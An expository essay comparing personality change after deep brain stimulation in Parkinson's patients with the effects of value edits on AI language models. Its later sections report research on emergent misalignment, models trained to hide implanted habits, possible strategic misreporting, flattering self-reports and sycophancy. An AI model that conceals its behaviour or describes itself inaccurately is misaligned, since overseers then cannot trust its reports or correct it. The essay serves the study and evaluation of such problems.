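Some newer electrodes have segmented contacts, which let the clinician direct the current to one side. Pugh and colleagues suggest using them to find out where stimulation has its effect. If stimulating the intended target causes the personality changes, they should occur even in patients with well-placed electrodes and the best settings, and they should grow and shrink along with the relief from symptoms. If current reaching neighbouring tissue causes them, the clinician should be able to change the patient's personality and symptoms separately. For example, directing the current away from the limbic area might end a man's irritability without worsening his movement.

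This method is better at detecting spread beyond the intended target than at confirming that stimulating the target has an effect. If relief and irritability always rise and fall together, the irritability may be caused by stimulating the target or by the relief itself.

Dutch researchers have planned a test of this kind for apathy. They had described three patients whose severe apathy disappeared when the current was moved to a contact higher in the subthalamic nucleus, away from the part linked to the limbic circuits. Their protocol, *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*, calls for 26 patients who are apathetic after DBS to spend a month on the usual contact and a month on a higher one. The trial is double-blind, which normally means that neither the patients nor their assessors know which setting is in use.

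### The control group nobody can easily recruit

When patients' symptoms improve and their personalities change at the same time, researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether stimulation or relief from symptoms caused the personality change. Pugh and colleagues specify that patients must be randomly assigned to this group, start out as ill as the stimulated patients, and improve as much without stimulation. If only the stimulated patients' personalities then changed, relief alone could not explain it. An ordinary control group would not be enough, because its members would probably improve less.

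Such patients are hard to find, because doctors usually offer DBS when other treatments have failed. Researchers could instead compare DBS with an older operation that destroys a small area of tissue. But in Parkinson's disease, DBS has fewer adverse effects and improves function more, so it would be wrong to randomly assign patients to the older operation. Pugh and colleagues see a possible exception if researchers could find enough patients who were unsuitable for DBS. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, since destroying tissue in these circuits might itself affect personality. They also doubt that the answer would justify the risks, because they think the moral weight of a change matters more than its cause.

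Patients with infusion pumps are a rough comparison group for DBS patients. The pump delivers levodopa gel continuously to the intestine, so it can relieve symptoms without an electrode in the brain. In the study by Scharfenort and colleagues, ten of the 15 pump patients said their movement had improved, compared with eight of the 17 DBS patients.

The pump patients, who had no brain stimulation, reported some of the same personality changes as the DBS patients, in fairly similar proportions. Ten thought they had become less conscientious, eight thought they had become more neurotic, and eleven relatives reported higher neuroticism in the patients. The disease, ageing or the study's low threshold for counting a change may therefore explain many of these changes.

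Most DBS patients, however, said their extraversion had fallen, while pump patients tended to describe themselves as more adventurous. Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that the cut in medication after DBS may partly explain the fall. But patients were not randomly assigned to the treatments, and the DBS patients were looking back over a median of four years, compared with six months for the pump patients, so their disease had had much longer to progress.

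A Brazilian study, *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 Parkinson's patients on medication and DBS, 23 on medication alone, and 23 people without the disease. All completed a 60-item NEO questionnaire about themselves. Both patient groups differed from the healthy group in agreeableness and conscientiousness, but not significantly from each other, which suggests that these differences come from the disease or its drugs. The three groups did not differ significantly in neuroticism or openness.

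The researchers concluded that DBS had no significant impact on personality, but the DBS group differed significantly in extraversion from both other groups, and its score was apparently the lowest. The researchers measured everyone only once, so the DBS patients may have been less extraverted before surgery. With 23 people in each group, the study was also likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was large, about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The results therefore neither show that stimulation lowers extraversion nor rule out moderate effects on the other traits.

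### What happened in EARLYSTIM

The EARLYSTIM trial avoided the problem of groups that differed from the start by randomly assigning 124 patients to DBS plus medication and 127 to medication alone, at 17 hospitals in France and Germany. On average, the patients were 52 years old and had been ill for 7.5 years, a shorter time than most earlier candidates for DBS. *Neurostimulation for Parkinson's Disease with Early Motor Complications* (Schuepbach, Rau and colleagues, 2013) reported the main results. The team included Schüpbach, Houeto and Agid from the earlier French studies.

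After two years, quality of life had improved by 7.8 points out of 100 in the stimulation group and worsened by 0.2 points in the medication group. The disease should have progressed about equally in both groups, so progression is unlikely to explain the difference.

In *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone*, Lhommee, Wojtecki and colleagues (2018) analysed the same patients' behaviour. On the Ardouin Scale, the score for behaviours linked to too much dopamine fell by 1.26 points with stimulation and rose by 1.12 points with medication alone (p < 0.0001). Psychological ups and downs during the day also decreased by 0.65 points with stimulation and hardly changed without it (p = 0.0028). The groups did not differ in their changes on the Ardouin score for behaviours linked to too little dopamine, the Starkstein Apathy Scale or the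 Beck Depression Inventory.

Changes in other drugs also favoured the stimulation group. Twelve of its patients stopped taking antidepressants, compared with four in the medication group, and one of its patients started an antipsychotic, compared with nine.

So behaviour can get worse over two years without an operation. If a man becomes more impulsive after DBS, his wife cannot assume that he would have stayed the same on tablets. The results are also evidence against the idea that DBS makes compulsive behaviour more common on average, at least in fairly young patients without dementia or severe depression. They do not rule out serious harm to a few people, because improvement in others can hide it in the average.

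However, the trial cannot isolate the effect of the current. The dose of dopamine medication fell by 39 percent in the stimulation group and rose by 21 percent in the medication group. Since these drugs can cause compulsive behaviour, the difference in dose may account for much of the difference in behaviour. The stimulation group had also had surgery and moved better than the medication group.

The two articles partly disagree about mood. Schuepbach and colleagues found that depression scores changed more favourably with stimulation, both on the Beck questionnaire (p = 0.02) and in examiners' ratings (p = 0.004). Lhommee and colleagues found no difference on the Beck questionnaire, perhaps because they used a different statistical model. Both articles report no significant difference in apathy, though in the main analysis it worsened by 2.8 points with stimulation and 1.6 without (p = 0.08).

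In 2018, Gilbert and colleagues used the trial to suggest that patients without stimulation have more psychiatric adverse effects. The figures from Schuepbach and colleagues support this for some problems but not others.

| Patients with at least one event | Stimulation plus medication (124) | Medication alone (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: psychosis or hallucinations | 0 | 6 |
| Serious: impulse control disorder | 1 | 5 |
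| Serious: anxiety | 0 | 2 |
| Serious: depression | 6 | 1 |
| Serious: suicide attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Death by suicide | 2 | 1 |
| Less serious: impulse control disorder | 18 | 15 |
| Less serious: depression | 21 | 23 |

An event counted as serious if it led to death, disability or a hospital stay with serious harm to health. The medication group had more serious psychiatric events in total, but serious depression was more common with stimulation. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives p-values of about 0.03 for psychosis, 0.06 for serious depression and 0.21 for serious impulse control disorders. Less serious impulse control disorders were slightly more common with stimulation.

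The medication group was also not a sham group, because its members knew they had had no operation and had no electrodes. Pugh and colleagues discuss a similar remark by Gilbert's group as though it concerned sham stimulation, and cite the French interviews of 2006, which had no control group. We would expect more hallucinations among people taking more dopamine medication, so a higher rate among them does not show that the current is harmless.

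Knowing which treatment a patient received could also have influenced the behavioural results. Patients who had hoped for surgery and were given tablets may have been disappointed, and those who had surgery may have wanted it to succeed. Schuepbach and colleagues had two experts score videos of the patients' movements without knowing each patient's group, but did not have behaviour rated blind. The Ardouin interview and the questionnaires also relied largely on what patients said about themselves, so the trial does not show whether their families would have agreed.

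### When symptoms ease after an adjustment

Evidence from individual patients can come closer to isolating the effect of the current. Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients who had all developed psychiatric or behavioural symptoms after DBS. According to Gilbert and colleagues, these symptoms eased after the team adjusted the stimulation or repositioned the electrode.

Suppose a man stops gambling two days after his doctor moves the current, and he still walks well on the same dose of medication. Relief from his symptoms cannot explain the gambling, because he still has that relief and no longer gambles. Nor can the progression of his disease, which has not reversed. The current in its old location was probably sustaining the gambling. This is better evidence than switching the stimulator off would provide, because the gambling stopped while his symptoms stayed under control.

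Real cases are seldom so clear. Families ask for help when behaviour is at its worst, and some episodes would have subsided anyway. A doctor may change the medication in the same week as the settings. The patient, his wife and the doctor all know about the adjustment and hope it will work. If the behaviour returned at the old setting and stopped again at the new one, coincidence would be much less likely, but few doctors would restore a setting at which a patient had emptied his bank account. Ten cases are also too few to show how often an adjustment helps.

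Gilbert and colleagues report that both Mosley's group and Thomson's took the close timing as evidence that DBS can cause personality changes, without excluding other causes. That conclusion is reasonable for episodes of elation and impulsiveness. The evidence is weaker for mild, gradual changes, such as a man's growing bluntness, because people less often adjust the settings in response to them.

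### Blinding the patient, the relative and the clinician

Researchers could avoid many of these weaknesses by comparing two settings without telling the patient, his wife or the clinician who rates him which one is in use. A colleague who took no part in the ratings would program the settings in random order. Turning the current off would probably reveal which setting was in use, because the patient's tremor or stiffness would return. The two settings should therefore control movement about equally well but reach different tissue. The Dutch team hopes to achieve this with its two contacts.

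The medication dose would have to stay the same throughout. Each setting would need to last several weeks, because a wife could not tell within an hour whether her husband had become more considerate. After each period, all three people would answer the same questions about his behaviour and guess which setting he had been on. If they guessed right much more often than chance, the blinding would have failed.

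The ratings could then help explain why the reports conflict. If his wife's ratings of his temper rose and fell with the setting while his own stayed the same, she would be noticing an effect of stimulation that he missed. If his ratings of his feelings changed and hers did not, he might be feeling something he did not show. The clinician's ratings would show whether a hospital interview detects what his wife sees at home.

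If she were convinced that stimulation had made him harsh but gave him the same ratings at both settings, the difference between the settings would not explain her report. He could still have become harsher because of his illness, his lower dose of medication or an effect that both settings share. A single couple's ratings could also differ by chance, so the team would have to switch the settings several times or combine the results from many couples.

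## What AI models say about themselves after their values are edited

Stimulation can change both how a patient behaves and how he judges his behaviour, so his own account of the treatment's effects may be unreliable. Researchers face the same difficulty when they edit an AI language model's values and then ask the model about itself. They have some advantages over a DBS team, since they can keep an unedited copy, repeat a question hundreds of times and record every answer. Even so, the model's self-report often does not match its measured behaviour.

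### How researchers edit a model and question it

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine which one it is likely to write next. Developers set the weights by training the model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant.

Fine-tuning continues this training on a new set of examples. If the examples contain reckless financial advice, the weights shift until the model gives reckless advice too. Many researchers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, which they can attach or remove. A persona prompt is a lighter edit that leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher starts the conversation with an instruction, for example to act as a warm and cooperative person.

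To find out how an edited model describes itself, researchers may give it a personality questionnaire written for people, such as the Big Five Inventory, or ask it an open question about any unusual habits. They can also ask it to predict its own behavior, such as how often it would drop a correct answer if a user objected, and compare the prediction with what it does.

In each case, the self-report comes from the system that was edited. The same weights and prompt produce both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, so an edit can change either, both or neither. A DBS patient is in a similar position, but a relative who knew him before the stimulation can usually give an independent account. With a model, researchers can compare the edited and unedited copies by giving both the same questions and tasks.

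| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-report changes** | Models fine-tuned on false trivia answers | Models prompted to be agreeable |
| **Self-report hardly changes** | Models fine-tuned on bad legal advice | Some traits of models prompted to be self-controlled |

### Harmful models that describe themselves correctly, and others that do not

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They asked the models provocative questions and kept the most harmful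 of ten answers to each. They also had the models rate themselves in several formats, for instance as harmless or harmful. In one format, each of two languages stood for a trait, and the model rated itself by choosing which language to answer an unrelated question in.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models rose from 0.07 to 0.71, and their self-rated misalignment rose from about 0.04 to 0.62. When the team fine-tuned the same models again on correct answers, self-ratings fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43, mainly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair had worked.

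In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of harmful material. They then showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems, one well behaved and one not, and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on risky financial, medical and sports advice chose the badly behaved system 96 to 100 percent of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet when the team counted only the worst of ten answers to each test question, the copy trained on bad legal advice gave harmful answers to 92 percent of the questions, about as many as the copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice.

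The second group's self-reports had changed a little. On a scale from aligned to misaligned, these copies rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the unedited model. So the same copy could appear unchanged or somewhat worse, depending on how the team asked.

Even the correct reports may not show self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues showed each copy one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The copy trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99 percent of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when the answer was harmless. It seems to have chosen whatever a malicious assistant would say. If fine-tuning had pushed the model into playing a villain, the model could describe itself as one without any access to its own record or internal workings.

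### The Personality Illusion

Persona prompts can produce the opposite mismatch. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, September 2025) first compared six models before and after assistant training. It found that the training made the models describe themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and made most of their answers more consistent. The paper then compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models trained as assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

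The team then adapted tasks from human psychology. A card game measured risk-taking by how many of 32 cards the model chose to turn over. A word-association task measured social bias. To measure honesty, the team had the model answer factual questions and state its confidence twice. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, then gave it the same dilemma again with a user who disagreed.

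Self-reported traits were poor predictors of what the models did. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82 percent and was the only one clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues next prompted the models to be agreeable, in three different styles, and checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received the prompt. Each standard deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness on the questionnaire multiplied the odds that the model had received the prompt by between 35 and 80. For sycophancy, the multiplier was at most 1.4, and some of the sycophancy results were not significant. A prompt to be self-controlled likewise raised self-rated self-control but had no significant effect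 on risk-taking.

This second prompt also comes closest to a case where neither self-reports nor behavior changed. It had little effect on how extraverted or neurotic the models said they were, or on the risks they took. But it did change other self-ratings, so the edit did not fail completely. Clear examples of complete failure are hard to find, perhaps because researchers seldom report them.

The experiment may overstate the gap between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. A model that has just been given a list of adjectives for an agreeable person can score high on agreeableness by staying consistent with those words. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so an agreeable person may not give way in an argument about a moral dilemma.

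The same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), therefore asked narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, about what researchers find in people. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

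But within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so it may just be following them. When the team put the task in a new conversation, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and social bias. For social bias, however, the link was reversed, and models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

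Human questionnaires might also miss the ways in which models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about AI models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five consistent traits. Yet when 151 people rated the same models' replies to ordinary requests, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' self-reports was only 0.09.

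Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings, though with 25 models even that is uncertain. For caution the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated caution most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Contreras points out that this does not fit Vazire's finding that people judge themselves about as well as others do on traits that are easy to see.

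*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models, even though researchers built the test scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements. These comparisons between models do not show whether a model's self-report would reflect a change within that model.

### Strangers to Themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model's description of itself is about that model at all. They ran nine models from six companies on nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning step.

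In the sycophancy test, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. The model then estimated its own rate for each subject, and its score was the correlation between the estimates and the measurements. A model scored well if its estimates were higher for the subjects in which it gave way more often. Llama 3.3 70B estimated its own rate at 0 percent for every subject, which scores zero.

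Blandfort and Pawar then varied what the model could see and whom the question was about:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model on itself, shown its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
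| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. The small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. The other models' figure of 0.35 is somewhat inflated, because averaging several sets of answers removes noise. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers matched its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar concluded that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and repeat it in the first person.

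Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so almost none of the variation in ability was specific to individual models, which left them little distinctive to report about themselves. But self-reports also did badly in the tests of whether models broke company rules while handling customers' requests, where nearly all of the variation was specific to individual models. The newest and largest models were not detectably better than small ones at describing themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

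Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They first taught the models to predict features of their own next answer, such as its second word. Accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46 to 74 percent for Llama and from 34 to 70 percent for Qwen. The correlation between the models' self-reports and their behaviour across situations rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. A patient in the same position would know what he is about to say but not how often he interrupts people.

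*Looking Inward* (2024) had reported more encouraging results. It describes models that learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and that adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the gain in predicting single answers, but it did not carry over to general dispositions. They hypothesise that the computation that produces an answer already contains information about that answer, whereas no single computation contains information about how often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations.

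Fine-tuning models on records of their own rates taught them to report those rates, but it also changed the behaviour. Some of the models then partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Describing a behaviour that nobody named

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments with freely available models.

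In one experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of choosing a gamble for a larger reward over a smaller, guaranteed one. No example mentioned being a risk-taker. When the researchers asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, every answer they scored was consistent with its training. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly in 82 to 85 percent of answers. In a third, a model trained to steer a user into saying a secret word revealed the word in 56 to 72 percent of answers.

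These models had learned something about themselves that was not written in their training data, but the mechanism may be simple. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce the effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The pattern might make the model favour the word "risk" whether the subject is a lottery or the model itself, so its self-description could be accurate without any self-examination. The pattern for risk also had little effect on answers to questions about code, which suggests that the training had not created a general ability to describe oneself.

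Two models trained on insecure code described themselves differently. Bozoukov's model said its code was insecure, while Weckauff and colleagues' model always chose the description of a well-behaved AI. The teams used different versions of Qwen and asked different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A model may be able to correctly report the habit its training examples demonstrated but not the wider harm that came with it.

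### Training a model to report its own changes

If untrained self-reports are weak, researchers can try training models to give better ones. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what the fine-tuning changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known habit, and trained a single adapter so that every copy described its own habit. They could then attach this adapter to a copy with a habit that was not in the adapter's training data.

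The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden habits, such as quietly promoting one country's interests. The models' makers had trained them not to reveal these habits. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their habit correctly at least once. An AI investigator with access to the adapter had the right habit among its ten guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when it had the next best tool instead.

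However, the adapter also produced many false reports. When it was attached to a model with none of the habits it had been trained on, it tended to describe one of them anyway. Some of the copies used to train it had never shown their intended habit in tests, and leaving them out made no significant difference. So the adapter may partly reveal what a model's training contained, even if the model doesn't behave that way. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the adapter on seven other implanted behaviours and found that it missed some altogether, consistently naming wrong ones instead. Their own method, which also uses the fine-tuning data, detected all seven and roughly halved the false reports.

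Outside the laboratory, a developer is more likely to change a model's values by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models made for many different purposes and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. In one set of tests, the models based on Qwen were right 13 percent of the time and those based on Gemma 29 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

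A new kind of adapter raised these figures to 73 and 61 percent. When both the model and the type of harm were new to the adapter, it scored 56 and 52 percent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48 and 51 percent, so for Gemma the adapter was barely more accurate.

### How a self-report can be wrong without deceit

A false self-report is a lie only if the model has the right answer available and gives another. Most of these errors have simpler explanations. Models are trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants and rewarded for sounding like good ones, so they can produce a fluent answer that would suit almost any assistant. If fine-tuning changes a model's behavior but not this stock answer, its self-report will no longer be accurate.

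What models say about themselves also depends on how the question is asked. Contreras asked about the same habits through direct statements and through short scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. A developer who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a trait.

Models also tend to give answers that people approve of. On tests where a high rate was harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On one test of dangerous behaviour, models denied any such behaviour when the question named any particular model, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general.

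To check whether this was concealment, Blandfort and Pawar used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. The method did not produce better answers. But Blandfort and Pawar still cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, and tests by Shenoy and colleagues show that training can suppress a correct report.

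An edit may also change the standard a model uses to rate itself, like response shift in patients. The models that Weckauff and colleagues made harmful rated their own very harmful answers as less harmful than they were, and their harmless answers as more harmful. But they made the same errors when rating other models' answers, so their ratings may only have been guesses near the middle of the scale.

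A patient with unawareness of deficit could usually judge himself reasonably well before his illness. Unedited models already describe themselves poorly, so there may have been no self-knowledge for the edit to damage. The patients whom Rankin and colleagues studied also described their former selves specifically. A harmful model that calls itself cautious and balanced might be describing its former self too, but the description would fit most other assistants equally well. Researchers could tell whether the model is describing its former self or a typical assistant by asking about a trait unique to the unedited copy.

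### When a self-report still carries evidence

Self-reports are most useful when the question is about the specific behaviour shown in the fine-tuning examples, as in the experiments on gambling and insecure code. "Do you write secure code?" is a better question than "Are you a good assistant?" A developer should also ask the unedited copy the same question. If both copies have the same flattering bias, a difference between their answers is more informative than either answer alone.

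An unfavourable report after fine-tuning deserves attention because it runs against the bias towards favourable reports. It is weaker evidence when a persona prompt or a trained adapter could have produced it. A favourable report is much weaker evidence. Three of the six harmful Qwen models described themselves as well behaved. If half of all harmful models and every harmless model did so, a model with a 50% chance of being harmful would still have a one-in-three chance after describing itself that way.

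The developer can also ask both copies about AI assistants in general. If the edit shifted that answer as much as the model's answer about itself, the model may be giving a new opinion of all assistants rather than describing its own behaviour.

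## Measuring a change in an AI model's character from outside

A model's description of itself is weak evidence of how an edit has changed it, so developers also measure the change from outside. They can give the model the same tasks before and after the edit, have a second model grade the answers, collect reports from people who use the model every day, or examine the model's internal activity. An outsider can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself, even with the same information. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model the record of how another model had behaved in some situations and had it predict the behaviour in others. Its predictions correlated with the actual behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

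### What behavioural tests leave out

A behavioural test is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the scores will stay the same if an edit changes something the prompts do not bring out.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Results from OpenAI's behavioural tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it within days.

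The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied partly on the same ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training will produce more of it, and this will look like an improvement in the trial. The expert testers' impression was right, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have had the same impression of harmless updates, so we can't tell how reliable such impressions are.

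Even a test of the right trait may not predict how the model behaves in other situations. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of nine existing tests and measured how models behaved in them. The average correlation with the original tests' results was only 0.14. A model that stops flattering users in one set of prompts may still flatter them in another.

### A behaviour that nobody trained

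An edit can also bring out a trait with no obvious connection to its purpose, as emergent misalignment shows. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They call two behaviours coupled if fine-tuning a model on one makes the other appear. For example, earlier researchers had found that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created couplings in two stages. They first invented a character called Ducky, who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends, and trained a model on 1,000 documents about Ducky, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. To test whether it would also urge people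 to give up their human friends, they gave it ten messages about trouble with a friend and collected ten answers to each. They repeated the experiment with two other characters, one that loves owls and acacia trees and one that studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

| Training | Answers showing the behaviour that was not the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Documents only | 0% |
| Question-and-answer examples only | 0% |
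| Documents, then examples of a similar but different behaviour | 0–10% |
| Documents, then examples of the target behaviour | 23–93% |

The last row covers two models and all three characters. A judge model, which is an AI model that rates another model's answers, used a written criterion to decide whether each answer showed the behaviour. When Hahm and colleagues had two judges from other companies grade the same answers, both gave a range of 25 to 93 percent. An answer that names world conquest as the speaker's goal is not hard to recognise, though the three judges could share a bias.

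The behaviour came from the first-stage documents, which had described it. They also described the connection more strictly than ordinary text would, for instance with the claim that anyone who does not prefer owls has no favourite tree. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form in the same way when developers train large models on ordinary text. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often a user would encounter each behaviour, because there were only ten questions for each.

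Still, the experiment shows why developers must check whether an edit has changed traits it was not meant to change. A developer who wanted a rubber-duck science tutor and tested only its science explanations would have called the edit a success. Testing the model before the second stage would not have revealed the problem either, because the unwanted behaviour had not yet appeared and scores on mathematics and general knowledge had hardly changed. Similarly, a clinic that measured only tremor after DBS would not find out that a patient had started gambling.

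The developer has to test for a broad range of traits, because reading the training documents may not reveal which ones to check. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of its answers, even though no document connected whisky with rubber ducks.

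A preliminary check that takes little effort is to prompt the model for the intended behaviour and see what other behaviours appear. When Hahm and colleagues prompted the model trained on text about Ducky to talk like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in about 45 percent of its answers, without any second stage of training.

### How a judge model can create a change

A judge model can grade thousands of answers by the same criterion, and it has no history with the model it grades. But it misses some real cases and wrongly flags some harmless answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both errors with a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

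true rate = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

The catch rate is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and the wrong-flag rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Researchers estimate both by having people label a sample of the answers.

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of a model's answers as sycophantic before an edit and 20 percent after it. The judge catches 90 percent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8 percent, before the edit and 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18 percent, after it. The real increase is therefore slightly larger than the raw increase of 8 percentage points.

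Now suppose that the edit also made the model warmer, and that the judge mistakes some warm but honest answers for flattery. If its wrong-flag rate rises to 12 percent, the rate after the edit is only (0.20 − 0.12) ÷ (0.90 − 0.12), or about 10 percent. Most of the apparent change has disappeared:

| Per 1,000 answers | Before the edit | After, 5% wrong flags | After, 12% wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
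| Flagged by the judge | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 74 | 159 | 92 |
| Flagged wrongly | 46 | 41 | 108 |
| Actually sycophantic | 82 | 176 | 103 |

The judge's output is identical in the last two columns, so the developer can only tell them apart by having people label answers from the edited model as well as the original. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of wrong flags from 5 to 12 percent, people would need to label about 250 harmless answers from each copy. If they also labelled 50 sycophantic answers from each copy, and the judge graded 1,000 answers per copy, the corrected increase in the last column would be two percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

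*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites an experiment in which superficial features of style, above all apologetic wording, changed a judge's choice of the safer answer by up to 98 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when its errors differ between them. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma about 33 and 22 points behind. A different method, which used human labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 13 to 15 points.

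These judges were unusually poor at grading Gemma's biology answers, and one did barely better than chance. An edited model also resembles its original more closely than Gemma resembles Qwen, so a judge's errors may differ less between the two. But editing a model's character will probably change its style, and style misleads judges. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim if the rates differ.

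### What long-term users notice

People who have talked to a model every day for months resemble a patient's relatives. They know its earlier character, see it in situations that no test covers, and have a stake in what they report. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied users of Replika, an AI companion app. In a survey of 101 users recruited from online communities, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close human friend, but less close than to a family member.

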